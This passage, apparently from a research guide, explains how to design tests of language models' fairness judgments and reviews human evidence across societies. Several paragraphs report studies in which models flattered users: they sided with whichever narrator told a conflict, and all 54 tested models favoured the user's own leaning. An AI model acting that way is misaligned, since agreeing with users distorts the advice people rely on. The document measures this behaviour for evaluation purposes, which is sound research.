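Need adds $20 to the model's allocation in the theft versions but $5 in the betting versions. A researcher who used only one set of versions would miss this difference, which statisticians call an interaction. Detecting it requires varying the facts together as well as one at a time. The pattern roughly fits Elster's rule that people lose their claim to a minimum if they fell below it through their own choices.

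Testing all eight versions also uses runs efficiently, because every run helps to estimate the average effect of each fact. With 200 runs of each version, for instance, the researcher can estimate the effect of entitlement by comparing the 800 runs in which Ann earned the money with the 800 in which she won it.

If changing a fact doesn't change the model's allocation, the model may have overlooked that fact. Wang and colleagues recommend comprehension questions for complex tasks, as in experiments with people. In this test, these questions are better asked after the decision, because asking "Why did Ann get the $100?" beforehand would hint that the reason matters.

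### Why the source of the money has to be stated

If a prompt says only that Ann has $100 from the task and Ben has nothing, the model has to guess whether she earned it. People who have to guess tend to split the money more equally, even if they believe in rewarding merit.

*A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 222 students at George Mason University. The students added up numbers for five minutes. One member of each pair then got $20 and the other got nothing, based either on who had performed better or on a coin toss. The students then acted as spectators for other pairs, knowing who had the $20 but not who had performed better. Each made seven decisions, in which the chance that the money had been assigned by performance ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

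About three-quarters of the spectators were meritocrats, meaning they gave the winner more than half when the winner had certainly done better. They moved 11.5 percent of the money to the loser when performance had certainly decided the winner, and 47.4 percent when a coin toss had. When it was uncertain which had decided the winner, leaving the money alone risked a large mistake, because the loser might have been the better worker, while splitting it equally guaranteed a moderate one.

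Let *p* be the chance that the winner did better and *s* the share that the winner keeps. For a meritocrat who thinks the better worker should get everything, the mistake is *1 − s* if the winner did better and *s* if the loser did. Cappelen and colleagues assume that the spectator picks *s* to minimise

*p(1 − s)^α + (1 − p)s^α*

The exponent *α* sets how much worse a large mistake is than a small one. When *α* is 1, a mistake twice as large is exactly twice as bad, and the best choice is to leave everything with the winner whenever *p* is above one half. When *α* is greater than 1, the solution is

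*s / (1 − s) = (p / (1 − p))^(1 / (α − 1))*

The table shows what this means when the winner is 75 percent likely to have done better:

| *α* | Winner's share if 75% likely to have done better | Winner's share if certain to have done better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 68% | 100% |
| 4 | 59% | 100% |
| Very large | about 50% | 100% |

All five spectators hold the same view of fairness, but the one in the last row would look like an egalitarian in any test that left some doubt about who did better. The median meritocrat in the experiment had an *α* of 2.5, and 66 percent had one above 2.

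Cappelen and colleagues also surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States and Norway. In the survey's scenario, Andrew and Bob have done a job, and there is a 75 percent chance that Andrew did it better. Respondents were told to assume that everyone agreed the better worker should get the whole $200 bonus. Even so, they gave Andrew only 67 percent of it on average, and 15 percent of them gave him all of it.

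The respondents also disagreed about whether people with higher incomes have typically done a better job. On a scale from 0 to 10, Americans averaged 5.15 and Norwegians averaged 3.32. If a prompt doesn't say why Ann has $100, two judges with the same principle can therefore divide the money differently by making different assumptions about how she got it.

These results are about people, and models may handle uncertainty differently. The main versions of the prompt should state with certainty whether performance or a coin toss decided the winner. A researcher who wants to know what a model assumes can add a version that leaves this out. If a prompt gives a probability instead, it should make clear whether that is the probability that performance decided or the probability that the winner did better. A 50 percent chance that performance decided means a 75 percent chance that the winner did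 better, because a coin toss also picks the better worker half of the time.

### Cues that shouldn't matter

The sentence "Ben has no money left for food this week" introduces a need, but it also makes Ben more prominent in the text. The version without need should therefore include a sentence of similar length about him, which is why the case above mentions his savings. A further control might mention that Ben walked to the laboratory.

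Other controls change the claimants' names or the colour of their shirts. A difference in allocation is weak evidence unless it is clearly larger than the differences these changes produce. If Ann's share rises by 12 points when she earned the money, but also by 10 points when she is called Clara, the 12-point rise is weak evidence that the model tracks entitlement.

The model should see only one version of a case per conversation. If it sees more than one, it may recognise the comparison and adjust its answers. Most models seemed to do this in Lukk's study, where they split money equally between appeals that differed only in the name.

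### The role and the form of the answer

The spectator role is the best default because it gives the model no stake, even an imaginary one. It is also best not to give the spectator a persona. When Wang and colleagues assigned personas to models in economic games, the personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36 percent of comparisons, and in 48 percent when the persona was an occupation.

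In real use, the person asking is often one of the claimants. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and found that four models' judgments were fairly robust to superficial edits but highly sensitive to whose point of view the story was told from. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that, about 45 percent of the time, a model sided with the narrator in both tellings of a conflict. If Ann tells the story in every run, a tendency to agree with the user will look like respect for her earnings, so Ben should tell it in half of the runs.

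When the model acts as an adviser, the user's own leaning is another factor. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann gave about 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot before deciding. Some of the chatbots had instructions to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

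In the fairness task, a winner has $3 and there is a 75 percent chance that performance decided the contest. That makes it 87.5 percent likely that the winner did better. But the default opening message to the chatbot mentioned only "some chance" of each explanation. One participant, who was leaning towards giving more to the loser, never told the chatbot about the 75 percent. The chatbot suggested an even split or a two-to-one split, and the participant gave the loser $1.25. This chatbot was one of those instructed to be supportive, so its advice could reflect the instructions, the participant's leaning or the missing probability.

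For a cleaner comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann also wrote two opening messages for each of the 30 tasks, one for each leaning, and sent them to 54 other models. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's leaning than against it. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, though, people with opposite leanings ended up closer together than those who had decided alone, by an average of 0.22 standard deviations across all the tasks. The more supportive chatbot had no significant effect on the gap. A test of a model as adviser should therefore ask for a specific amount as well as reasons. Varying both the user's leaning and the source of the money would show which affects that amount more.

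The test should mainly measure how the model divides money between Ann and Ben, because a model can judge someone responsible without letting that affect the division. Dividing money also shows how much the model favors one over the other, although an even split is an easy default. A ranking forces the model to choose but doesn't show the size of the difference, and ratings let it score both as equally deserving without trading one off against the other. Researchers should collect any ratings in separate conversations.

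The model should also name an amount rather than pick from a list, because a list can change the answer. Hosseini and Khanna found this, and so did Wang and colleagues, who point out that fixed options may also lead a model to draw on similar questions in its training data.

Discarding refusals can distort the results. Suppose a model leaves everything with Ann in half of the lottery runs and declines to choose in the other half. If the researcher discards the refusals, the model will seem to side with lottery winners every time. Of the 12 published experiments on models that Wang and colleagues reviewed, only four reported how many answers were invalid.

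### Wordings, orders and currencies

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, measured how much small changes to the prompt affect results in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each one ten times on eight models. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message).

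Most models usually split the money equally, whatever the prompt. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku hardly departed from an equal split when the wording, sum or unit changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people tend to give away a smaller share of larger sums. The long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini.

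All of this concerns the level of giving. If a wording adds ten points to Ben's share in every version, sensitivity stays the same. But if a wording makes the model answer "half" every time, sensitivity falls to zero. The researcher should therefore use many wordings, and use each one in all eight versions of the case.

Some changes of unit alter the allocation problem. "BTC" and "Bitcoin" mean the same thing, but 100 yen is much less money than 100 dollars. Einwiller and colleagues also tried litres of water and kilograms of rice, which people need in a way they don't need bitcoin. A test of need should leave such units out of its controls.

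The test should also vary the order of the claimants and options. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, reversing the two options changed a model's verdict in 14.3 percent of ambiguous moral cases. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore presents every pair of options in both orders and describes this as standard practice. But a model that is consistent when the order changes can still be easy to sway. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, extra training in moral argument reduced the reversals to 6.6 percent, yet the model sided with both narrators almost as often as before.

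### Cases that a model can't recite

The dictator game, the ultimatum game and the grapefruit problem were published decades ago, so a model may have learned the usual answers along with the questions. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) separates memory from reasoning by changing the payoffs. In its altered ultimatum game, a responder who refuses an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. It tests offers from 10 to 50 points, with 20 games for each. A model that follows the new payoffs refuses an offer of 37 points, while one that repeats the familiar pattern accepts it.

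The grapefruit problem is easy to alter in the same way. With 12 of each fruit, Jones needs 8 grapefruit for both men to get the same amount of vitamin. With 15 of each, he needs 10, which gives each man 1,000 milligrams. A model that still gives him 8 may have memorized the published answer.

Any new numbers should be checked so that different rules still give different answers. If there are 12 of each fruit and Smith absorbs 100 milligrams from each one instead of 50, giving both men the same amount of vitamin means giving Jones all 12 grapefruit. He would also end up with all 12 in a market where each man started with half of everything, so the answer wouldn't show which of the two rules the model is following. New numbers alone may not be enough if the model recognises the story, so at least some of the cases should have new stories too.

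### Human answers to the same questions

If the aim is to compare a model with people, both have to answer the same questions. In the pirate study, Han and colleagues compared the models with 150 people who had answered the same questions in an earlier experiment. Some of these people had said whether their share of the treasure was acceptable, and others whether they would like to swap it for another pirate's. Han and colleagues counted "acceptable" and "no swap" as signs that the share seemed fair:

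| Question | People who judged their share fair | GPT-5.6 Terra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is your share acceptable? | 73% | 30% | 43 points |
| Would you like to swap? | 31% | 26% | 5 points |

GPT-5.6 Terra's answers look very different from people's on one question and quite similar on the other. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 25 percent on the question about acceptability to 46 percent on the one about swapping, while people's rate fell. Replacing "acceptable" with "fair" also lowered the models' rates, as did asking about the whole allocation instead of "your share".

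Han and colleagues found in the written reasoning of three models that the question largely determined which standard the models applied. They mostly checked whether they had a proportional share or envied anyone when asked about acceptability, but mostly considered their own gain when asked about swapping. Researchers who compare human answers to one wording with a model's answers to another may therefore be comparing different decisions.

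A model's agreement with people also depends on which cases are in the test. The models in this study agreed with people most when a share was very large or very small, where people also agreed most with each other. Han and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for cases where people agree and cases where they don't. Otherwise, a researcher could raise a model's score by adding easy cases.

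### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models act as spectators in the lottery version and the earned version of a case, which Almås and colleagues called Luck and Merit. Each model answers each version 200 times, and the researcher counts how often it favours the winner:

| | Merit | Luck | Average | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% | 70 points | 63 to 77 |
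| Model 2 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0 points | −10 to 10 |

The models have the same average, but only Model 1 tracks entitlement. The intervals come from the standard error of a difference between two proportions. If *m* is the proportion in Merit, *l* the proportion in Luck and *n* the number of runs of each, then

*standard error = √(m(1 − m)/n + l(1 − l)/n)*

For Model 1, the standard error is √(0.09/200 + 0.16/200), or about 3.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 7 points. For Model 2 it extends about 10 points, so these runs can't rule out a small effect of who earned the money. Narrowing Model 2's interval to 3 points in each direction would take about 2,100 runs of each version.

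These calculations treat every run as independent evidence about how the model responds to merit and luck. If the 200 runs come from ten wordings with 20 runs each, the runs are not independent, because runs of the same wording tend to resemble each other. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to correct for such clusters. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times as large as the uncorrected one, while on another it was 10 percent larger.

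For example, Model 1's sensitivity in the ten wordings might be 100, 100, 95, 90, 85, 80, 60, 45, 30 and 15 points. The average is still 70. The standard deviation is about 31 points, and dividing it by √10 gives a standard error of 9.7. With only ten wordings, the right multiplier is 2.26 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 48 to 92. Model 1 still clearly responds to merit, but the estimate is much less precise than it first appeared.

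More runs of the same wordings hardly help. If *W* is the variance between wordings, *R* the variance between runs of one wording, *k* the number of wordings and *r* the number of runs of each, then

*standard error = √((W + R/r) / k)*

Extra runs reduce only the part with *R*. In this example, doubling the runs to 40 per wording lowers the standard error from 9.7 to about 9.4. Spreading the original 200 runs over 20 wordings, with 10 runs each, lowers it to about 7.2, if the new wordings vary as much as the old ones.

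Miller advises against lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to remove the variation between runs. At a temperature of zero, a model that picks between two answers always gives the more likely one. A model that favours the winner in 55 percent of Merit runs and 45 percent of Luck runs would then do so in 100 percent and 0 percent, and its sensitivity would rise from 10 points to 100. A model that favours the winner in 90 percent of Merit runs and 55 percent of Luck runs would do so every time in both, and its sensitivity would fall from 35 points to 0.

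It is better to keep the default temperature, as Wang and colleagues recommend. If the developer provides the probability of each possible answer, and the model answers without reasoning first, the researcher can use those probabilities instead of repeated runs. Otherwise, some noise is unavoidable. *evalci* (2026) points out that scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

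### Two hundred runs are not two hundred people

The method Almås and colleagues used to estimate how many people hold each fairness view gives absurd results for Model 2. Suppose that in both versions the model leaves everything with the winner in 55 percent of runs and splits equally in the rest. The method would classify it as 55 percent libertarian, 45 percent egalitarian and not at all meritocratic. It would classify a program that ignored the prompt and tossed a slightly biased coin the same way.

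A researcher can test whether people's views are stable by asking them again. Suppose 100 people answer the Luck version and 55 favour the winner. If their views are stable, more or less the same 55 will favour the winner the next day. If each person instead answers at random, with a 55% chance of favouring the winner, only about 30 will do so both times. A model's runs all start from the same prompt with no memory of one another, so there is no equivalent of going back to the same person. Asking again within one conversation doesn't solve this, because the model can see its earlier answer and may repeat it.

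*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) expresses the difference as a formula:

*total variance = average variance within each person + variance between people's averages*

In the example, all of the variation is between people if their views are stable, and within people if they answer by tossing a coin. Repeated runs of one model show how much its answers vary, but not whether it has reproduced the differences between people.

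Models usually vary less than people do. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on a range of cognitive tasks, found that repeated runs of GPT-5.2 had 72 percent of the human variability, compared with 38 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 percent for Gemma 4 and 10 percent for Claude Opus. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) raised the temperature as high as 2 in a language task, and the model's answers still barely changed. If a model puts nearly all of its probability on one answer, raising the temperature adds little variation.

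Describing a person to the model doesn't remove the problem. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered survey questions repeatedly as the same described person. After accounting for the details in the descriptions, its answers varied only 12 percent as much as those of real people, ranging from 4.5 percent for life satisfaction to 31.5 percent for loyalty towards leaders.

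The intervals for people and models also mean different things. An interval from 200 randomly chosen Americans covers uncertainty about other Americans. One from 200 runs covers uncertainty about further runs of the same model and, with the correction for clusters, about similar wordings. It doesn't cover other models or the next version of the same one. Asking a model to estimate how 100 people would divide the money avoids treating runs as people, but it measures the model's predictions about people, not how the model itself would divide the money.

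### Looking inside the model

Even a well-designed test leaves some doubt about why a model's answers change. The model might represent who earned what in a general way, or it might just respond to phrases such as "typed more letters". Researchers can help separate these explanations by testing the model on new wordings and stories, and by examining its internal activity.

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in the dictator game. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one described the model as a "generous" decision maker and the other as a "selfish" one. The model gave away an average of 49.1 percent with the generous prompt, 22.1 percent with the selfish prompt, and 46.4 percent with a prompt that used neither word.

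To compare the model's internal activity in the two cases, they used sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into many simpler patterns called features. They looked for features that differed between the prompts in a consistent direction across nine versions of the pair, and kept the 2,048 with the strongest association.

To test whether these features affect the choice or are only associated with it, Zhang and colleagues ran the generous prompt but replaced the activity of some of the features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks made the model give away 10.3 points less. Replacing a similar number of randomly chosen features from the rest of the 2,048 changed the amount by only 0.6 points.

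They then turned the difference between the two prompts into an adjustment to add to the model's activity under any prompt. It also worked in other games, such as the trust game, where an investor decides how much to hand over to someone who may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money, but it invested 43.2 percent when the researchers pushed its activity in the generous direction and 2.8 percent when they pushed it the other way. The same adjustment barely changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it wasn't just making all numbers larger or smaller.

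This is evidence that the model uses some of the same internal features in several social decisions, which its choices alone can't establish. But the evidence concerns generosity, so it is mostly about how much the model gives. A model could have features like these without distinguishing earned money from a lottery prize. The evidence also comes from a single small model, and examining a model this way requires access to its internal workings, which the developers of the most capable models don't usually provide.

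To study entitlement with the same method, a researcher could use prompts that differ only in whether Ann earned the $100 or won it. Replacing the activity of selected features in a Luck run with their values from a Merit run should make the model favour Ann more often. If the same replacement also worked in a story about farmers and their harvests, the model would probably have a fairly general representation of earning. If it worked only in the story about typed letters, the 70 points might depend on that story. As a control, the researcher could try the replacement on prompts where someone earned money but nobody has to divide anything.

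## How much do fairness norms differ between societies?

Most of the people whose answers could be compared with a model's are students or citizens of a few rich countries, and their answers may not represent people elsewhere. University students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta all played the ultimatum game in much the same way. But in 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon. They offered 26 percent of the money on average, compared with 48 percent among students in Los Angeles playing by the same rules. The most common Machiguenga offer was 15 percent, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. Henrich (2000) used the comparison to question the assumption that people everywhere make economic decisions in the same way.

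### Offers in fifteen small-scale societies

The Machiguenga result might have come from a peculiarity of one experiment, so a team of field researchers ran the game in other small-scale societies, where people live by foraging, herding or small farming and mostly deal with each other face to face. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), which follows a short report from 2001, compares 15 of these societies in 12 countries. The 564 pairs each played once, without learning each other's identity, for a sum worth at least a day's local wages.

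| Society | Main livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | Whale hunting and trade | 19 | 57% | 4 of 20 invented offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | Farming and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and farming | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | Forest farming | 14 | 43% | 2 of 15 |
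| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and farming | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Forest farming | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Forest farming | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | Forest farming | 15 | 25% | 0 of 14 |

Responders differed as much as proposers did. The Tsimane accepted every offer, though nearly half were 30 percent or less. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20 percent or less. The Au and the Gnau refused offers of more than half about as often as offers of less than half, which neither self-interest nor envy would predict. Henrich and colleagues connect this with how people in these villages, and across Melanesia, compete for status by giving gifts. Accepting a gift there creates a debt, which the giver may call in at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support.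 People therefore often refuse very large gifts, and may have brought the same caution to the game.

To check whether proposers made high offers only because they feared refusal, Henrich and colleagues used the refusals in each society to estimate which offer would have earned a proposer the most. Wherever they could make this estimate, the average offer was higher than the one that would have earned the most, clearly so in about half of the societies. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the difference. Even among the Shona of Zimbabwe, whose offers would take the least risk aversion to explain, a proposer would have to value a 50% chance of winning $9 at only four cents.

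Pessimism about refusals might explain the offers, though. Proposers had no statistics on refusals, and Henrich and colleagues simulated 1,000 sets of responses that a proposer might have imagined. Under the most pessimistic set for the Machiguenga, the best offer was 25 percent, and their actual average was 26 percent. The two figures were even closer for the Mapuche of Chile.

Three of the groups also played the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. The Orma gave 31 percent, compared with 44 percent in the ultimatum game, the Tsimane 32 percent compared with 37, and the Hadza 20 percent compared with 33. They may therefore have offered more in the ultimatum game partly to avoid a refusal. But hardly anyone in these groups gave nothing in the dictator game, which is the most common choice among students.

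### Markets, whales and village collections

To explain the differences, Henrich and colleagues ranked the societies on several measures. To produce each ranking, the field researchers stood in a line and compared the group they had studied with those of the people on either side, swapping places until nobody needed to move. One ranking measured how much people's livelihood depends on cooperating with others outside their immediate family. The Machiguenga came near the bottom, because each family can more or less support itself, and Lamalera came top, because hunting whales takes large crews. Another ranking measured how much people buy and sell. The team averaged this with rankings for settlement size and political complexity to make an index of market integration.

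If *C* is a society's rank for cooperation and *M* is its index of market integration, the formula that best fits the offers is

*average offer = 0.261 + 0.021C + 0.012M*

It accounts for 47 percent of the variation between the societies' averages, after an adjustment for the number of variables. Applying it to some of the societies shows where it works and where it doesn't:

| Society | *C* | *M* | Offer from the formula | Actual offer |
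|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Achuar | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Quichua | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

The last two rows are the most awkward for the theory. The Achuar and the Quichua in the study live in the same place, make their living in the same way and often marry each other. The researcher also paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The formula gives them the same offer, but the actual averages were 18 points apart. (With 29 proposers between them, some of that could be chance.)

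Within a society, the people who trade the most generally don't make the highest offers. In six groups, those who worked for wages offered about the same as those who didn't, and the Orma were the only clear exception. Among the Tsimane, offers varied from village to village, but a village's distance from the nearest market town made no difference. If markets make people more generous, they seem to do so by changing what a whole community expects rather than through individual traders' own experience. Henrich and colleagues can't tell whether markets encourage sharing or sharing makes it easier for markets to develop.

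Local customs explain some cases better than the rankings do. When a crew in Lamalera catches a whale, a designated person cuts it into shares for the crew and many others, and most proposers there offered exactly half or more. The Hadza share meat too, but with many complaints, and hunters sometimes wait outside the camp until dark to sneak their meat home. In another game, players could pay into a common fund that the experimenter then increased and divided equally. The Orma named it "the harambee game" because they recognised it as a *harambee*, a village collection for something like a road or a school. They contributed 58 percent of their money on average.

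### Did everyone play the same game?

These parallels with daily life also support an objection to the project. If someone in Lamalera offers more than half because the task reminds them of dividing a whale, the offer shows how people there think whales should be divided, but it might not show how they would divide money from another source. Two of the researchers encouraged such associations. One explained the game to the Aché by comparing it with how they share the fat of hunted animals, and the other invited the Achuar and the Quichua to a *minga*, a communal work gathering.

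Henrich and colleagues mostly accept that people interpret the games through their own customs, and treat this as part of the explanation. They deny that differences in procedure produced the results. Henrich ran the same version with the Machiguenga, the Mapuche and the Los Angeles students, and got average offers of 26, 34 and 48 percent. The invitation to a *minga* can't explain the gap between the Achuar and the Quichua either, since both groups received it.

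Many of the players couldn't read, so some may have misunderstood the rules. In most places, the researchers tested players first and excluded those who had trouble. Among the Mapuche who passed, how well players understood the game didn't predict their offers. Hadza women who understood the game better did offer more, but Hadza women also offered more in larger camps, so understanding may not have been the cause.

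The small samples are a more serious problem. Two of the herding groups had only ten pairs each. The formula relies on about 15 averages and on rankings by people who had run the games. An outside expert who hadn't seen the results ranked the societies' political complexity almost exactly as Henrich did, but nobody checked the other rankings this way.

A second round of experiments improved the measure of market integration by replacing the ranking with the share of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. Communities that bought more of their food again made higher offers, including in the dictator game. *Science* published the results in 2010, and a 2014 volume edited by Jean Ensminger and Henrich describes the experiments at length.

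The second round also included a game in which an onlooker can pay to fine someone for an unfair division. Frank Marlowe and colleagues reported in 2008 that people in larger and more complex societies paid to punish more. Punishing on behalf of strangers may matter more in a large town than in a small camp, where someone who is tired of a stingy neighbour can move away. The game measures how willing people are to punish, which is a separate question from what they think is fair.

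### Why these games can't compare the three factors

In all of these experiments, the players divide a windfall without knowing whether the other person is hungry or has made bad choices. The average offers therefore show how levels of sharing differ between societies, but not how much a Machiguenga farmer or an Aché hunter would change the division if one of the players had worked for the money.

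Customs in the same societies suggest that the weight given to contribution differs too. In Lamalera, the harpooner, the crew and the sailmaker each have a claim to particular parts of the whale, so contributing to the hunt counts, though people who did nothing also get some. Aché hunters give up their share of what they kill, and how much a hunter's family receives is not consistently related to how much he brings back. Both groups offered about half or a little more in the ultimatum game, so the offers alone don't show this difference.

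Even the differences in how much people offer are smaller than a list of averages suggests. The proposer's society accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in individual offers, so most of the variation is between people in the same society.

### Earned and unearned money in Kenya

In *How Fair Shares Compare*, Jakiela (2014) varied entitlement directly. As dictators, 533 adults from farming villages in western Kenya and 185 students at the University of California, Berkeley, each divided a sum of money with an anonymous partner. The money came either from rolling a twenty-sided die or from picking one kind of bean out of a mixture for ten minutes, which paid a fixed rate per gram. The dictator had produced the money in half of the treatments, and the partner in the other half. All dictators decided in advance how they would divide each possible sum.

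The design separates how someone got the money from who got it. If the dictator rolls a die in one version and the partner sorts beans in the other, both change at once. The effects on the partner's share were as follows:

| Change | Kenyan villagers | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator earned the money instead of winning it | 4 to 5 points less | 16 to 20 points less |
| Partner earned the money instead of winning it | About 3 points less | 20 to 24 points more |
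| Partner won the money instead of the dictator winning it | 19 points more | 15 to 19 points less |

(These are estimates from a statistical model that allows for the many dictators who gave nothing, so they aren't simple differences between average gifts. The ranges come from different versions of the model.)

The students distinguished sharply between earned and unearned money. Among the villagers, the effect in the first row was on the edge of statistical significance, and the effect in the second could easily be chance. Whose money it was mattered much more to the villagers than how that person had come by it. They gave partners who had produced the money more than 40 percent of it on average, whether it came from beans or a die, but gave 26.5 percent when they had rolled the die themselves.

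Comparing partners who sorted beans with dictators who rolled a die would have hidden this. The villagers would have seemed to reward work, because their partners got much more in the first case. The same mistake is easy to make with a language model if one prompt describes Ann's earnings and the other describes a prize that went to Ben.

The small average effect also hides differences by location and schooling. Compared with what they gave partners who had won the same amount, dictators in villages near a paved road gave more to partners who had earned a lot and less to those who had earned little. The turning point was about 198 shillings, close to the average earnings of 200, so earning the money made no difference on average. People who had finished primary school followed almost the same pattern. In more remote villages, dictators gave about 7 points less to partners who had earned the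 money, whatever the amount. People who hadn't finished primary school gave them about 9 points less.

So the comparison is partly between levels of schooling rather than between Kenya and the United States. The students were also seven years younger on average, and about two-thirds of them were women. The African university students in the typing experiment by Cappelen, Moene and colleagues did respond to how much each person had produced, though they also weighed need. Schooling may itself change people's views. Jakiela, Miguel and te Velde (2025), in *You've earned it*, combined a randomised trial with a dictator game and found that doing better at school made young Kenyan women less willing to take money that others had worked for. It also moved them towards an equal split, so the same cause can increase both respect for earnings and equal sharing.

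### Merit among children, need among herders

Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello (2015) also isolated entitlement, in an experiment where children from three societies earned rewards together and some contributed more than others. German children divided the rewards in proportion to what each had produced. Children of the Samburu, Kenyan herders among whom the elders hold authority, ignored how much each had contributed. Children of the Hai//om in Namibia, who still partly live by hunting and gathering, shared more equally than the other two groups and gave contributions a little weight. Children seem to learn to reward the more productive child in some societies but not in others, or at least not by that age.

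Evidence on need comes from Maasai herders in East Africa, many of whom have *osotua* partners (the word literally means "umbilical cord"). A herder whose herd has become too small may ask an osotua partner for animals, and the partner is expected to give what the herder needs if they can spare it. Neither keeps a record of debts. How much the herder asks for depends on what they lack, which makes this a clearer case of tracking need than a high average offer in a game.

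The anthropologist Lee Cronk tested the idea by telling some Maasai players that a trust game was "an osotua game". The investors then handed over less than in games without this description, and their partners returned less. This fits the view that osotua means giving people what they need, rather than generosity in general, since nobody in the game was short of anything. However, the experiment changed only how the game was described, not how much anyone needed. To measure sensitivity to need, Cronk would have had to vary it, for example by telling some players that their partner had lost most of a herd. Comparing societies would then require presenting an equivalent loss to people elsewhere.

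The same experiment could measure the effect of responsibility by varying the cause of the loss. One person could have lost a herd to drought, while another sold theirs to pay for drink. Small-scale societies would be interesting places to try this, because neighbours often know exactly how a person became poor, whereas a spectator in an online experiment knows only what the researcher reveals.

### Sixty countries

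*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on entitlement. It reports a version of the Luck, Merit and Efficiency experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which contain about 80 percent of the world's population. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each country in 2018, including more than 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

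Each respondent decided how to divide $6, adjusted to local prices, between two real workers from the same online marketplace. Each decision was made under one of the same three treatments as before: luck, merit, or luck with a cost for moving money. The respondent could leave all the money with the winner, move a quarter of it to the other worker, or make the two payments equal.

Around the world, people accepted more inequality when performance, rather than luck, had decided who earned more. An early presentation of the results, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), reports that this difference raised the Gini index by 0.26, while making it costly to redistribute money raised it by 0.05. Merit therefore mattered more than this cost outside the United States and Norway too. But the size of merit's effect varied widely, mainly because people disagreed about how much inequality to accept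 when it came from luck. People in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, accepted less inequality than people elsewhere when a lottery had decided earnings, and more when performance had.

The presentation also orders the 60 countries by their averages:

| Country | Inequality left after a lottery (1 = least) | Inequality left when performance decided (1 = least) | Effect of performance (1 = largest) |
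|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Canada | 2 | 42 | 1 |
| Egypt | 5 | 23 | 7 |
| United States | 28 | 57 | 11 |
| Germany | 37 | 29 | 33 |
| Bangladesh | 40 | 1 | 58 |
| India | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 58 | 59 |

Small differences in rank may not be real, because each average comes from a sample, but the larger contrasts are still informative. China and Bangladesh are next to each other in the last column because who performed better mattered comparatively little in both. But the Chinese accepted almost the most inequality from performance, and Bangladeshis the least. Norwegians and Canadians accepted the least inequality from luck, though Canadians accepted far more from performance than Norwegians did. A single ranking from "egalitarian" to "unequal" would hide both contrasts.

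Kenya as a whole ranks 42nd for the effect of performance, below average but well above China and India, where the effect was close to zero. The difference from Jakiela's results in Kenyan villages might be due to the national sample or to the task, since spectators gave up nothing to reward a worker, while Jakiela's dictators had to give up their own money.

### How Western is the meritocratic view?

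The method for estimating the shares of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians is nearly the same as in the American and Norwegian experiment. By this measure, meritocrats are a substantial group in many Western countries but a small one in China, India and many other low- and middle-income countries. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues report a correlation of 0.62 between a country's share of meritocrats and the logarithm of its income per person. Libertarians were most common in China and India, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*, which draws on an interview with Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers.

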